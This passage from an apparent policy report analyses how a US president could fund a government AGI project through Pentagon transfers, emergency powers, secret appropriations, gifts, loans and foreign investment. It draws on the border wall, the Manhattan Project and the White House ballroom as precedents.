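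The Pentagon can also move spare cash from its working capital funds into its operations accounts, which can pay for cloud computing. The working capital funds sell fuel, repairs and other services to the armed forces and are supposed to break even. No statute caps the total transferred, but the secretary of defense must notify Congress first, and the funds must keep enough cash to pay their own bills. OpenOMB's *Department of Defense Working Capital Funds* records a $970 million transfer under this authority in 2026.

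### Emergency powers

A president who declares a national emergency gains powers under many statutes, but few of them provide money. The most important here is section 2808 of Title 10 of the US Code, which lets the defence secretary build projects that Congress has not authorized if they support the use of the armed forces in the emergency. The secretary pays for them with military construction money that the department has not yet committed elsewhere, and must notify congressional committees but does not need their approval.

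A president could classify a data centre on an army base as military construction, but he could not fund a large one under section 2808. The Pentagon's guide lists a limit of $500 million for projects under that section, or $100 million within the continental United States, while a frontier data centre costs tens of billions.

The Pentagon has some faster purchasing powers that do not need a declared emergency. The guide lists one for up to $100 million of urgent development that exploits an "emergent technological advancement", and another for up to $200 million to fix weaknesses exposed by cyberattacks. Under these and several similar powers combined, the Pentagon could use no more than $650 million of fiscal 2025 money. That might pay for an AGI project's first few months of computing, after which its leaders would need a more permanent source of funding.

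### The border wall, 2019 to 2021

In his first term, President Trump used several of these routes at once to build a wall on the Mexican border after Congress had refused most of the money. He had asked for $5.7 billion, and the dispute shut down part of the government for 35 days. On 15 February 2019 he signed a law that provided $1.375 billion for fencing in one part of Texas, and declared a national emergency the same day. His administration then drew on other money:

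| Source | Amount | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Assets seized by law enforcement | About $600 million | Treasury Forfeiture Fund |
| Pentagon accounts, 2019 | $2.5 billion | Transfers, then a counter-drug statute |
| Military construction, 2019 | $3.6 billion | Section 2808 |
| Pentagon accounts, 2020 | $3.8 billion | Transfers, then the counter-drug statute |

The total was about $10.5 billion, nearly eight times what Congress had provided in February 2019. Only the military construction money depended on the emergency.

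A counter-drug statute let the Pentagon build fences along smuggling routes for other agencies, and the Department of Homeland Security asked it to do so. The Pentagon's counter-drug account had far too little money for this, so the Pentagon used section 8005 and a similar provision to move more into it. The first $1 billion came from Army personnel funds in March. The Democratic chairmen of two House panels refused to approve the transfer, and the Pentagon went ahead anyway, breaking the understanding that its own guide still describes. House appropriators tried to lower the ceiling on transfers for the next year, but the final law left it at $4 billion, and it has since risen by half.

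To free up the military construction money, the Pentagon postponed 127 projects, including some at bases in the districts of members who supported the wall. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end the emergency. Trump vetoed both resolutions, and neither came close to the two thirds needed to override him.

The Sierra Club and a coalition of border groups sued over the transfers. They argued that the wall was not an unforeseen military requirement, because Trump had been promising it since 2015, and that Congress had plainly denied the money. The administration replied that the "item" was counter-drug help for Homeland Security, which Congress could not have denied because the Pentagon had never asked Congress to fund it. A federal judge in California sided with the challengers and blocked the administration from using the money for construction.

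On 26 July 2019 the Supreme Court suspended the judge's order by five votes to four. It explained briefly that the government had sufficiently shown, at that stage, that these plaintiffs had no right to court review of whether the Pentagon had complied with section 8005. The Court did not decide whether the transfers were legal. In September GAO accepted the administration's narrow reading of "item" and found the transfers lawful. A federal appeals court rejected that reading in June 2020, but the Supreme Court left its suspension in place and construction continued.

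The government had finished about 450 miles of barrier, most of it replacing older fencing, when President Biden stopped construction on his first day in office. The Supreme Court later vacated the lower-court judgment without deciding who had been right. Biden's Pentagon returned about $2 billion to military construction. In 2025 a Republican Congress provided $46.5 billion for the wall in a reconciliation law.

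An AGI project could repeat several of these steps. The president could ask for money through one department and, if Congress refused, obtain it through another. On GAO's reading, for example, the Senate committee's proposed cap on Genesis-related work in the Energy Department would not obviously deny anything to the Pentagon. The Pentagon could also transfer money over committee chairmen's objections and sign contracts before the courts reached a final decision. It would not need an equivalent of the counter-drug statute, because its research accounts can already pay for AI.

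Section 2808 would be much less useful than it was in 2019. Congress capped it in the defence authorization act for 2021, which Trump vetoed partly because of the cap, and both chambers overrode him. Under the current domestic limit, Trump could have moved less than 3% of the $3.6 billion. The seized-assets fund would also be hard to use, because it pays for law enforcement. And while a partly funded wall still blocks some of the border, a cluster that received only a third of its money might be too small for its planned training run.

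### Computing for the intelligence agencies, 2026

The closest AI case so far is the secret $9 billion request for chips for the intelligence agencies. *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times report from late May reprinted by the Philadelphia Inquirer, says that Congress still had to approve the $9 billion, but that the administration "is also reprogramming $800 million" to get computing capacity sooner. It doesn't make clear whether the $800 million had already moved, where that money came from, or what legal authority allowed the move.

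The agencies wanted data centres for Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need a great deal of electricity and liquid cooling. Without these data centres, their classified networks could not run the newest versions of ChatGPT. Even with immediate approval, the agencies faced a long wait, because contractors cannot quickly convert ordinary data centres for classified work. If the agencies used an initial $800 million to prepare sites and power supplies, they might therefore save more time than one would expect from that amount.

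The most likely route is a separate transfer authority for intelligence. The Department of War's *Reprogramming and Transfer Action* (2026), dated 17 July, moved $23.8 million among classified programmes under the National Security Act and section 8089 of the defence appropriations act. Some of the money went from research to operations, and some from operations to equipment. According to the form, the action changed the purpose of the original appropriation. There is no mention of chips in the form, but the government could use the same authority for a much larger purchase.

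The agencies would have a fair case if they had to show that the need was unforeseen. The report says new models used more computing than many experts had expected a year or two earlier. But it also says the agencies had set aside too little money in past years, which sounds more like poor planning. A court would be unlikely to hear the argument, because few people outside the government would know enough to sue.

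The public may never see a vote on the $9 billion, because Congress can put such money in the classified annex to a defence bill, and members may approve it without mentioning chips in public. No published account connects the chips to the $12.1 billion for classified programmes in the June supplemental request. If Congress expressly refused the chip money, further transfers for the same item would be harder to defend. A cautious administration might therefore transfer what it could before asking Congress for the rest.

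### The Pentagon and medical research money

The Economy Act, a law from the 1930s, lets one agency order goods or services from another and pay for them out of its own appropriation. The other agency must generally be able to supply them more conveniently or cheaply than a private contractor could. The money keeps its original purpose and expiry date, so an agency can't use an order to buy something it could not lawfully buy itself. The Act does not require anyone to tell Congress about these orders.

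In September 2026 a dispute broke out over an agreement of this kind between the Pentagon and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. Rosa DeLauro said on 3 September that the Pentagon had signed it without telling Congress, and that it could open up "billions of dollars" meant for research on diseases such as malaria and HIV, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Defense Officials Attempt to Raid NIH Funds* (2026). NOTUS's *House Democrat Says the Pentagon Sought NIH Funds for Defense Use* reported that NIH officials disclosed the plan only after Democrats on the committee pressed them. Senator Patty Murray's office made much the same accusation in *Senator Murray on Pentagon Efforts to Rob NIH Funding*.

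The administration answered that the two agencies were collaborating on medical technologies. Tom Cole, the Republican chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, said that "not one dollar" had moved. He added in a committee statement that NIH's director had personally assured him that money for basic medical research would not fund unrelated work at the Pentagon. The Pentagon released the agreement on the Friday before a holiday weekend and confirmed that the parties had signed it about a month earlier, according to the Ars Technica report *NIH to use part of its budget*.

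NIH's *Interagency Agreement* (2026) gives each side some support. It commits no money by itself. For each project, NIH has to place a separate order, ensure the order fits NIH's own legal authorities, and transfer the funds before the Pentagon awards a contract. That is consistent with Cole's statement that no money had moved by early September. But the agreement sets no maximum sum and runs until September 2036, unless either party ends it with 180 days' notice or both agree to end it sooner. It also lets NIH pay for Pentagon staff and gives the Pentagon the final say over the requirements for products tailored to soldiers.

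DeLauro's "billions" refers to what the agreement might permit. Nature's *Revealed* (2026) put the projects involved at hundreds of millions of dollars, which seems a better guide to the first years. Legality would depend on the individual orders. NIH could lawfully fund a new antiviral drug that could serve both civilians and soldiers, but protective equipment for troops on a chemical battlefield would be much harder to justify as research on infectious disease.

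A similar agreement could bring civilian AI money into a military AGI project. The Energy Department might order a cluster "for scientific computing" through the Pentagon, whose officers would choose the contractor and manage the work. The Energy Department would still need a scientific use for the cluster, but a general-purpose cluster has many. If the Pentagon ran its own training on the cluster at night, Congress might find out only by asking for the usage records. A rider requiring advance notice of any AI order above, say, $50 million would give Congress an earlier warning.

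### How much a president could move in a year

Nobody has published an estimate of how much money a president could lawfully move to an AGI project in one year. The figures below are rough estimates, in billions of dollars. They assume that the 2026 rules apply for a full fiscal year, that Congress has neither funded the project nor expressly refused to, and that officials obey statutes but may override committee objections. They exclude money that Congress already provides for a purpose that covers the project, because nobody has to move it.

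| Route | Cautious | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Lump sums and small reprogrammings | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| General Pentagon transfers | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Intelligence transfers | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Working capital funds | 0 | 1.0 |
| Rapid purchasing and emergency construction | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Orders from other agencies | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **2.0** | **10.8** |

The general transfers make the biggest difference. The favourable figure is the whole $6 billion ceiling, on the assumption that an AGI counts as an unforeseen military requirement. The cautious figure is what might remain after a year of other demands. The upper figure for intelligence is based on the $1.5 billion ceiling in earlier defence acts, and may be wrong if Congress has changed it. The working capital figure is based on the $970 million transfer in 2026. The amounts for lump sums and orders from other agencies are guesses, since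 they depend on how broadly Congress has worded dozens of appropriations.

The table also leaves out the Pentagon's share of the 2025 reconciliation law, which the Department of War's *FY2026 Mandatory Funding Allocation Plan* puts at $153.3 billion across 261 subsections. Most of that money has a stated use, such as shipbuilding. Breaking Defense describes a swap in which the Pentagon could, in theory, move procurement money into operations and then replace the procurement money with reconciliation money. An AGI project could benefit from the same swap, but the first step would still use up transfer authority.

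In a year without a major war, $5 billion seems a reasonable central guess for how much a president could move. That could start a small classified effort, but even the favourable total is less than a tenth of the yearly cost of frontier-scale computing. Moving money would probably be harder in the second year, because the need would no longer be unforeseen and Congress would have had time to forbid it in the defence bill.

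These are estimates of what a president could move lawfully. Covering the two military paydays in October 2025 took $11.8 billion from other accounts in under three weeks, more than the total of the favourable column.

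## Secret appropriations and the Manhattan Project precedent

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, started on money Congress had provided for other things. Officials later asked Congress for more without telling most members what it was for. A few congressional leaders knew, and one suspicious congressman nearly forced an investigation. A president who wanted a secret AGI project could cite this precedent, but it doesn't show that Congress will pay for a weapon none of its members know about.

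### The first money

Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account released by the government in August 1945, traces the first transfer of funds to early 1940, when the Army and Navy provided $6,000 for research materials without having to ask Congress. The committee in charge worked inside the Bureau of Standards, a small federal laboratory that Congress had set up in 1901.

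In October 1941 President Roosevelt promised to find funds for a larger effort, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. That December, officials gave the physicist Ernest Lawrence $400,000 to continue his work on separating uranium, according to the Energy Department's history on OSTI. *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, a progress report by Vannevar Bush, the government's research chief, mentions the budget director, Harold D. Smith, in connection with the funding. So the White House budget office knew about the project well before Congress did.

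The sums grew quickly once the Army had to build factories. In December 1942, Bush's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* estimated the total cost at about $400 million. The Army's Chief of Engineers had already supplied $85 million from construction funds under his control. Bush's committee proposed that the president ask Congress for the other $315 million early in 1943. In the meantime, it wanted the Chief of Engineers to sign contracts for more money than he had, pay for them from any funds he controlled, and repay those accounts later.

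The committee also wanted the government to cover contractors against any loss, because it saw a very slight chance that an accident would destroy all life over a large area. Both proposals would ordinarily have violated the Antideficiency Act, but Congress had given the president exceptionally broad contracting powers for the war. A 1958 law still allows the government to make similar promises to contractors for unusually hazardous defence work during a national emergency.

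### The hidden accounts and the seven leaders

The Manhattan Project had no regular budget in its first years. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, recalled that the War Department gave it existing funds as it needed them (quoted in Pry 2010, *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, a study for a Pentagon agency). For fiscal years 1945 and 1946 the project needed new appropriations, and officials hid the requests inside others. Until July 1945 most of the money came from two Army accounts, "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production", whose names were accurate enough but did not reveal that the money was for a bomb.

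By the end of 1946 the project had received about $2.3 billion and spent $2.19 billion. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) converts the total to $22 billion in 2008 dollars, an average of about $4 billion a year over five fiscal years. The original estimate for 1942 to 1944 had been $148 million. A public programme that cost fifteen times its first estimate would have faced hostile hearings long before it ended.

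In February 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and Bush met with House Speaker Sam Rayburn, majority leader John McCormack and minority leader Joseph Martin. According to Groves, Stimson went through the finances, Marshall explained how the bomb fitted into the war plans, and Bush described the science and what the weapon could do. The House leaders agreed to get the money into the coming appropriations bill. Rayburn would learn in advance where in the bill it was, and the leaders would tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question those items.

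Four senators heard a similar briefing in June: the majority and minority leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White, and the two senior members of the military appropriations subcommittee, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* says eight legislators knew about the project, one more than Pry lists, and gives the 1944 funding as $800 million.

The Congressional Research Service writes instead that the leaders handed over a "blank check" while they "remained completely in the dark". It cites Groves, but in the passage that Pry quotes, Groves describes a detailed briefing. A briefing seems much more likely, at least for the House leaders. A War Department memorandum from early 1945 also mentions that Stimson had discussed the project with them about a year before.

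| Date | Money | Who in Congress knew what it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1940 | $6,000 from the Army and Navy | Apparently nobody |
| December 1942 | $85 million from Army construction funds | Apparently nobody |
| First half of 1944 | New money for fiscal 1945, inside Army accounts | Seven leaders |
| February 1945 | $1.2 billion spent so far | The leaders, while a subcommittee knew only that the work was secret and vital |

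The precedent shows that Congress can vote for money in proper form while most members have no means of judging its use. It does not show that a president can build a secret weapon without appropriations, since Congress did vote for the large sums. The seven leaders, Republicans as well as Democrats, could judge how the money was used, but they learned of the project more than a year after Roosevelt had approved the plants. By then, stopping it would have meant abandoning them half-built in the middle of a war.

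### Members who asked questions

The Manhattan Project employed about 120,000 people, and members of Congress heard about it from their constituents. Senator Harry Truman, who chaired a committee investigating waste in war production, decided to send the committee to the site at Pasco, Washington, where the Army was making plutonium. The War Department refused the visit, and its secretary, Henry Stimson, persuaded Truman to leave the matter until after the war. Truman still did not know about the bomb when he became vice president, and Stimson briefed him only after Roosevelt died.

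In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Under Secretary Robert Patterson (1945) told Stimson how he had obtained money for the Manhattan Project while keeping it secret, which he called "a constant problem." In early 1944, he talked Albert Engel, a Republican on the House military appropriations subcommittee, out of visiting the project to look for waste. When the "Expediting Production" account ran short in February 1945, Patterson asked a House subcommittee in closed session for permission to move other Army money into it. He told members that the president had ordered the work and that it had cost $1.2 billion so far, but declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee did not object.

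Engel was angry when he heard about this. On 24 February he and two friendlier colleagues met Patterson and Groves, and Engel said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson replied that he did not know the nature of the project himself. If that was true, the official asking Congress for the money could not have explained what it was for.

Engel's threat was serious because the subcommittee's bill was due on the House floor that Wednesday, and a single member could have asked about the project in open debate. Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads. He also suggested that the leaders choose two senators and two congressmen, for their discretion, to see the main sites. Engel and four colleagues from the Appropriations Committee toured the Tennessee site that May. Engel had used the approaching vote to obtain some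 information, but it was about waste and would not have helped him decide whether the United States should build an atomic bomb.

### How secret funding works now

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), the Manhattan Project set the pattern for later secret programmes, including "black" budgets and minimal notice to Congress. Congress put part of that pattern into law with the CIA Act of 1949. The Act lets the agency spend money on confidential, extraordinary or emergency purposes and account for it "solely on the certificate of the Director". The director's signed statement that the agency spent the money takes the place of receipts. The Act also lets other agencies transfer money to the CIA, with the budget office's approval, despite the usual limits on transfers between appropriations.

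For decades a few senior members of the armed services and appropriations committees supervised the CIA. Senator Mike Mansfield and others often proposed a joint committee instead, according to a CIA review of a history of the period. The Church Committee, a 1975–76 Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, objected that hiding the agencies' money in other budgets left most members of Congress unsure what any open appropriation paid for. Both chambers then created permanent intelligence committees.

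Since 1985, intelligence agencies have generally been able to spend money on an activity only if Congress has specifically authorized it. A classified annex to a public law lists the programmes and amounts. Members of Congress can usually ask to read the annex in a secure room, but they cannot discuss it in open debate. A member who proposed an amendment to cut a secret AGI programme would therefore have trouble explaining the amendment to colleagues.

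The public sees only total intelligence spending, not how it is divided. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending* (2007), the Clinton administration released the totals for 1997 and 1998, but later ones stayed secret and lawsuits failed to force their release. A 2007 law required annual publication of the national intelligence total, though the president can waive the requirement, and the Pentagon now publishes a separate total for military intelligence. For fiscal 2024, the two were $76.5 billion and $29.8 billion. An outsider might notice if the combined total rose by $30 billion in a year, but an extra $3 billion for AI could look like ordinary growth.

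The Pentagon protects its most sensitive work in special access programmes, which restrict information to named people even among those with the right clearance. Section 119 of Title 10 of the US Code requires the defence secretary to report each programme's cost and purpose to the defence committees every year, and to notify them 30 days before starting a new one. A parallel law covers the Energy Department's nuclear weapons work, but not its civilian science offices.

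The secretary can waive the normal reports when he decides that they would harm national security, but he must then give the information to the chairman and the senior minority member of each defence committee. The law counts three panels in each chamber, so at most twelve members would be told about a waived programme, and fewer if someone holds two of those seats. That is not many more than Stimson briefed in 1944, but these members have a legal right to the information before the programme starts. That right depends on the executive branch obeying a notice requirement, and the Pentagon ignored one in the Bergdahl exchange.

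### The taxpayer who sued

The Constitution requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account of the Receipts and Expenditures of all public Money". William Richardson, an insurance claims adjuster, thought the CIA's secret accounts broke this rule. According to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Supreme Court Rejects Taxpayer Challenge to CIA Secrecy*, he first sued in 1968 and lost, then sued again, and a federal appeals court allowed the second case to proceed.

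The Supreme Court reversed that decision 5–4 in *United States v. Richardson* (1974). It held that Richardson lacked standing, meaning he had not suffered the kind of personal injury required to bring a case in federal court, so it did not decide whether secret accounts are constitutional. Richardson had argued that without seeing the accounts he could not follow how the government spent his taxes or vote intelligently. Chief Justice Warren Burger answered that every citizen could say the same, so the complaint belonged in politics.

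Richardson relied on *Flast v. Cohen* (1968), which had let taxpayers challenge federal spending that allegedly supported religion. Burger read *Flast* as applying only when Congress used its taxing and spending power in breach of a specific constitutional limit, whereas Richardson was attacking the rules for the CIA's bookkeeping. Justice Potter Stewart argued in dissent that the Constitution requires the government to publish its accounts, and that a citizen owed that information should be able to sue for it.

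Stewart's argument is attractive because, under the majority's view, there may be no one who can enforce the duty. Burger accepted that possibility and said it supported leaving the subject to Congress and the voters. But voters cannot easily punish a government for spending they do not know about. The decision remains good law. Go Syfert's *United States v. Richardson* lists later cases that rely on it, including a 2024 Supreme Court decision. A taxpayer who suspected the CIA of funding an AGI would almost certainly lose in the same way.

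### The case for secrecy

Officials in 1942 had a good reason to keep the bomb project secret. Bush's committee thought Germany might be six months to a year ahead, and admitted that it had almost no real information. From a public appropriation, Germany would have learned that the Americans considered a bomb practical and how much they were prepared to spend on it. A rival could similarly learn from a public AGI budget how large a training run to expect and when, and might speed up in response. Thieves would also learn which sites were worth attacking.

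In a 1949 book that Pry quotes, Bush defended the arrangement on democratic grounds. He argued that members of Congress are good at judging people, and that they funded the bomb because they trusted their leaders and the leaders trusted Stimson. Relying on trust is reasonable in a legislature where nobody can master every subject, but it requires an official whom congressional leaders trust as they trusted Stimson. Pry doubts that today's partisan Congress could match that trust, even against an equally grave threat.

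Secrecy did not work well against the Soviet Union, the adversary that mattered most after the war. The government opened more than 1,500 leak investigations, but Soviet spies still obtained enough to help Moscow start its own crash programme. Meanwhile, Engel was arguing for a list of road and housing costs. Congress could protect an AGI project's technical details and still know more than it did then. It could publish the project's annual funding total and let every member of the defence committees see its purpose, test results and safety record in closed session. O'Keefe's proposed research office would give those members staff who could understand the material.

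### Whether an AGI project could be hidden

The Manhattan Project was easier to hide because the war was so expensive. In its peak year, the project took about 1% of federal spending, most of which was going to the military. A classified AGI effort costing $10 billion a year would take a similar share of the Pentagon's 2026 appropriation. But frontier-scale computing is far too expensive to hide in a classified annex. A year of it would cost more than all federal defence research and development in fiscal 2024, which the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics puts at $105.7 billion.

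Electricity use would also make a secret AGI project hard to hide, though it would reveal the size of the site and little about what the computers were doing. A one-gigawatt data centre draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, so utilities, local officials and anyone with satellite pictures would know about it. Oak Ridge, the Manhattan Project's secret city in Tennessee, had 75,000 residents, yet the Army kept its purpose secret. That would be easier with a data centre than it was with a uranium plant, since a data centre that trains an AGI looks much like one that stores business records.

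Few companies make the chips, so a very large government order would be hard to hide from other buyers waiting for chips. American accounting rules require a listed company to disclose when one customer provides a tenth or more of its revenue, and they count the whole federal government as one customer. A company might partly avoid this because securities law lets the head of a national security agency, acting on presidential authority, excuse a cooperating company from some bookkeeping duties. The agency must send the intelligence committees a yearly summary of these exemptions, so again a few members of Congress might find out.

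The project would have the least to explain if it rented computing through cloud contracts that agencies already hold. If ten agencies each ordered $500 million of computing a year, the total would be $5 billion, enough for the low end of the range for a small classified effort. The cloud company would buy the chips in its own name, and at a company of Amazon's size the extra revenue would be too small to stand out in the accounts. Each order would still need an appropriation whose purpose covered it, but most agencies can justify buying cloud services. However, a large training run works best on chips at one site or a few closely linked sites, so the company's engineers would know that the ten orders were for a single project.

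Researchers' absence from public work might reveal a secret AGI project before its spending did. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals, and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. If a few hundred well-known AI researchers stopped publishing and moved to jobs they couldn't describe, their former colleagues would probably suspect a secret project too.

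A president could probably hide the purpose of a small project from most of Congress for a year or two, especially inside a purchase with an ordinary explanation, such as chips for the intelligence agencies. Hiding it from all of Congress would mean breaking the laws that require notice to Congress. A project on the largest scale would be visible to everyone, so the president would have to describe it misleadingly to hide its purpose.

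## Paying for the project without new appropriations

A president who could not move enough money from other programmes could seek it from companies, donors or foreign governments, and an AI system might eventually earn money itself. Federal law makes it hard for an agency to spend money that Congress did not provide, but it puts far fewer limits on a company that spends its own money.

### Why agencies cannot keep what they receive

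Officials who receive money for the government must deposit it in the Treasury as soon as practicable, without deductions, and nobody can then spend it without an appropriation. In *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2006), GAO applied this rule even to $20,000 that a court had ordered trucking company officers to pay the agency for the cost of investigating them. The agency asked whether it could keep the money, and GAO said it could not, because Congress already paid for such investigations. An appropriation sets the maximum size of a programme, and an agency that adds outside money without statutory permission exceeds that maximum. Budget lawyers call this augmentation.

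If the Energy Department sold $2 billion of computing time to drug companies, the same rule would send the whole amount to the Treasury, and the department could not use any of it to buy chips. The main exceptions are for money that a statute lets the agency keep and for certain repayments. For example, if a supplier had overcharged the department by $50 million, the department could take the refund and spend it again.

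An agency cannot avoid the rule by having someone else collect the money. In 1996 a federal appeals court held that the fees that travel agents paid into military recreation funds in return for business on bases belonged in the Treasury. A president who told a chip maker to pay an AGI project's building contractor in return for an export licence would have the same problem.

### Standing appropriations

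Congress can waive these limits in advance, and the Constitution places very few requirements on how it does so. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024). The bureau, which regulates consumer lending, draws its money each year from the Federal Reserve's earnings. Its director decides how much it needs, up to a cap of about $734 million in fiscal 2022. Lenders argued that this arrangement was not an appropriation because it had no end date and let the agency choose its own budget.

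The Court disagreed by seven votes to two, holding that an appropriation only has to identify a source of public money and the purposes for which the government may spend it. It does not have to set a fixed sum or, except for the army, a time limit. The Court also held that money which would otherwise go to the Treasury's general fund counts as Treasury money, so an agency that intercepts such money still needs an appropriation to spend it.

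The lenders had warned that Congress could do the same for any agency, and that the bureau would keep drawing money forever unless both chambers stopped it. The Court answered that the Appropriations Clause does not forbid this. Justice Elena Kagan added that nearly two thirds of the 2022 federal budget did not depend on periodic appropriations. A Congress loyal to the president could therefore give an AGI project permanent funding by passing one law. If the Pentagon ran the project, opponents could cite the two-year limit on army appropriations, but the executive branch has said since 1904 that the limit does not cover weapons and equipment.

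No such income exists for AGI today. Most of the money spent without annual votes goes to pensions, health care and interest on the debt, and officials cannot lawfully buy chips with it. The 2025 reconciliation law comes closer, because it gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare laboratory data for AI and to begin work on "self-improving" models for science, but the department had to commit that money by 30 September 2026. The law's much larger defence funds are available until September 2029, but most of that money is for other purposes.

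### Revolving funds and loans

A revolving fund can keep what it earns. Budget Counsel's *Revolving Fund* explains that the law creating one counts as a permanent appropriation, so the rule on Treasury deposits does not apply. It adds that the Navy reportedly had such a fund in 1878. If Congress created a fund to sell computing to federal agencies, the fund could buy a cluster, charge for its use and buy the next cluster with the fees. But the agencies would pay from their own appropriations, so the fund would bring in new money only if it could also sell to private buyers. It could spend its income only on the purposes in its statute.

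Loans let the government support far more spending than Congress appropriates. Under a 1990 law, an agency that makes a loan needs an appropriation only for the loan's expected lifetime cost to the government. If the Energy Department expected to lose 2% of a $10 billion loan, it would need an appropriation of $200 million. The 2025 reconciliation law gave the Pentagon $500 million to support up to $100 billion of loans for critical minerals and related industries, which works out to an expected loss of only 0.5%.

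The executive branch makes these estimates itself. If they turn out too low, a standing appropriation covers the difference, so an administration that wanted to build quickly would have a reason to estimate low. But a loan would not give the government ownership of a cluster, and the borrower has to look able to repay it. Loans therefore suit power plants better than secret training runs. In November 2025, for example, the Energy Department lent $1 billion towards restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy.

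An executive order of July 2025 told the commerce secretary to support large data centre projects. According to the AI Now Institute's *Reassert Congressional Authority over White House AI Executive Order Overreach*, the order suggests loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, which are promises to buy what a project produces. The institute wants Congress to attach conditions to all of these. Congress can do so because the order provides no money. An official also could not sign an offtake agreement without funds to cover it.

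### Gifts and the White House ballroom

President Trump's new White House ballroom is the clearest recent test of how large a project a president can fund with gifts. He announced it in July 2025 as a 90,000-square-foot building that donors would pay for, and in October contractors demolished the East Wing to make room. The ballroom's price has reached $400 million. Congress has appropriated $2.475 million a year for White House repairs, less than 1% of the ballroom's price.

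Reason's *With His Grandiose White House Ballroom Plan, Trump Again Asserts the Power* (2026) describes how the administration's lawyers combined several laws to pay for the ballroom without a new appropriation. Congress lets the National Park Service accept donations and spend them through a trust fund. Under the Economy Act, which governs orders between agencies, the Park Service would pay the office that runs the president's residence to build the ballroom. Judge Richard Leon agreed that this was a "Rube Goldberg contraption" and ordered above-ground work to stop.

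A federal appeals court upheld his order on 7 August 2026. Millett and Garcia (2026), in *National Trust for Historic Preservation v. National Park Service*, found that the government very likely had no authority to build the ballroom. Congress allows the Park Service to spend donations only to benefit its own work or in connection with that work. The government's lawyer conceded that the Economy Act could not widen the Park Service's powers. Since 1912, Congress has also required its express permission for any new building on federal parkland in Washington. The government claimed no constitutional power of its own to build the ballroom.

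Construction continued anyway. In the Supreme Court's *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026), five justices suspended the order on 31 August because the preservation group probably had no right to sue. They did not decide whether the ballroom was legal. Chief Justice John Roberts and three colleagues thought it probably was not, because they doubted that an appropriation of a couple of million dollars for maintenance authorized spending hundreds of millions in donations. The suspension lasts while the government seeks full review. CBS News' *Supreme Court temporarily allows White House ballroom construction to continue* reports that the administration had already told the Court that the work was "beyond the point of return".

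Donors may not end up paying for all of the ballroom. WXXI News' *Supreme Court allows Trump's ballroom construction to continue for now* (2026) put the expected cost to taxpayers at $300 million or more. According to headlines collected by fedbudgetguy in June, senators suspected that $352 million from Secret Service personnel and training had gone to the ballroom, and Democrats claimed that money from the 2025 reconciliation law was also paying for it. If they are right, the gifts paid to start the project, which made it easier to justify spending public money on it later.

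A gift-funded AGI project in the Energy Department would have a stronger legal case than the ballroom. A statute lets the energy secretary accept gifts to help the department's work and spend them, and no law like the one from 1912 would block a cluster at a national laboratory. The Pentagon has less freedom to use gifts. One of its gift laws mainly covers places such as hospitals, schools and museums, which is partly why the 2025 gift for military pay was so doubtful. Another lets it accept money for defence programmes generally, but it can spend that money only as Congress provides.

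The small size of private donations is a bigger obstacle than the law. The entire $400 million in private funding for the White House ballroom would pay for little more than a day of frontier-scale computing. Donors might also want something in return. *Legality of Trump's $400M in private funding for White House ballroom* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, says that the ballroom's donors include corporations with business before the government, which gave through a nonprofit intermediary. The White House's list of donors included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, any of which could help an AGI project more by lending it computers than by donating money.

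### Shares, export fees and foreign money

In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to buy about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion. Congress had already appropriated the money for semiconductor grants and a secure chip programme, and the department exchanged what it still owed Intel for shares. Critics doubt that the law on chip grants allows the exchange. But Intel agreed to the deal, so it is hard to see who could challenge it in court.

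The government's Intel shares do not come with a board seat, and they would not provide much money for an AGI project. Dividends and sale proceeds would go to the Treasury like any other receipt. A president might use a larger stake in an AI company to influence how it spent its own money, and that influence could be worth far more to him than the dividends. He would first need an appropriation that could lawfully pay for the shares.

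The legal basis for export fees is weaker. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licences. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a 2018 export-control law forbids fees for licence applications. The administration later wanted 25% on a more powerful Nvidia chip, and in January 2026 it set a 25% tariff on such chips when they enter the United States en route to other countries. Calling the payment an import duty avoids the most obvious constitutional objection. The tariff would raise $5 billion on $20 billion of sales, but that money also goes to the Treasury.

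Foreign governments have promised much larger sums in trade deals. In September 2025, Japan committed to investing $550 billion in the United States by January 2029, with AI among the eligible fields. The American president chooses the projects, and Japan risks higher tariffs if it refuses to fund them. South Korea promised $350 billion, including $200 billion in cash at no more than $20 billion a year. This money goes to companies and investment vehicles, so it can pay for a data centre without passing through a federal agency. However, Japan and South Korea expect a return on it, and much of Japan's share will probably be loans and guarantees. The tariff threat behind these promises also weakened in February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers.

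If foreign governments paid an agency directly, Congress could follow a precedent from the 1991 Gulf War. Allies pledged about $54 billion towards the war, and Congress set up a special account for their cash, which the Pentagon could spend only through appropriations.

### Companies that pay for the work themselves

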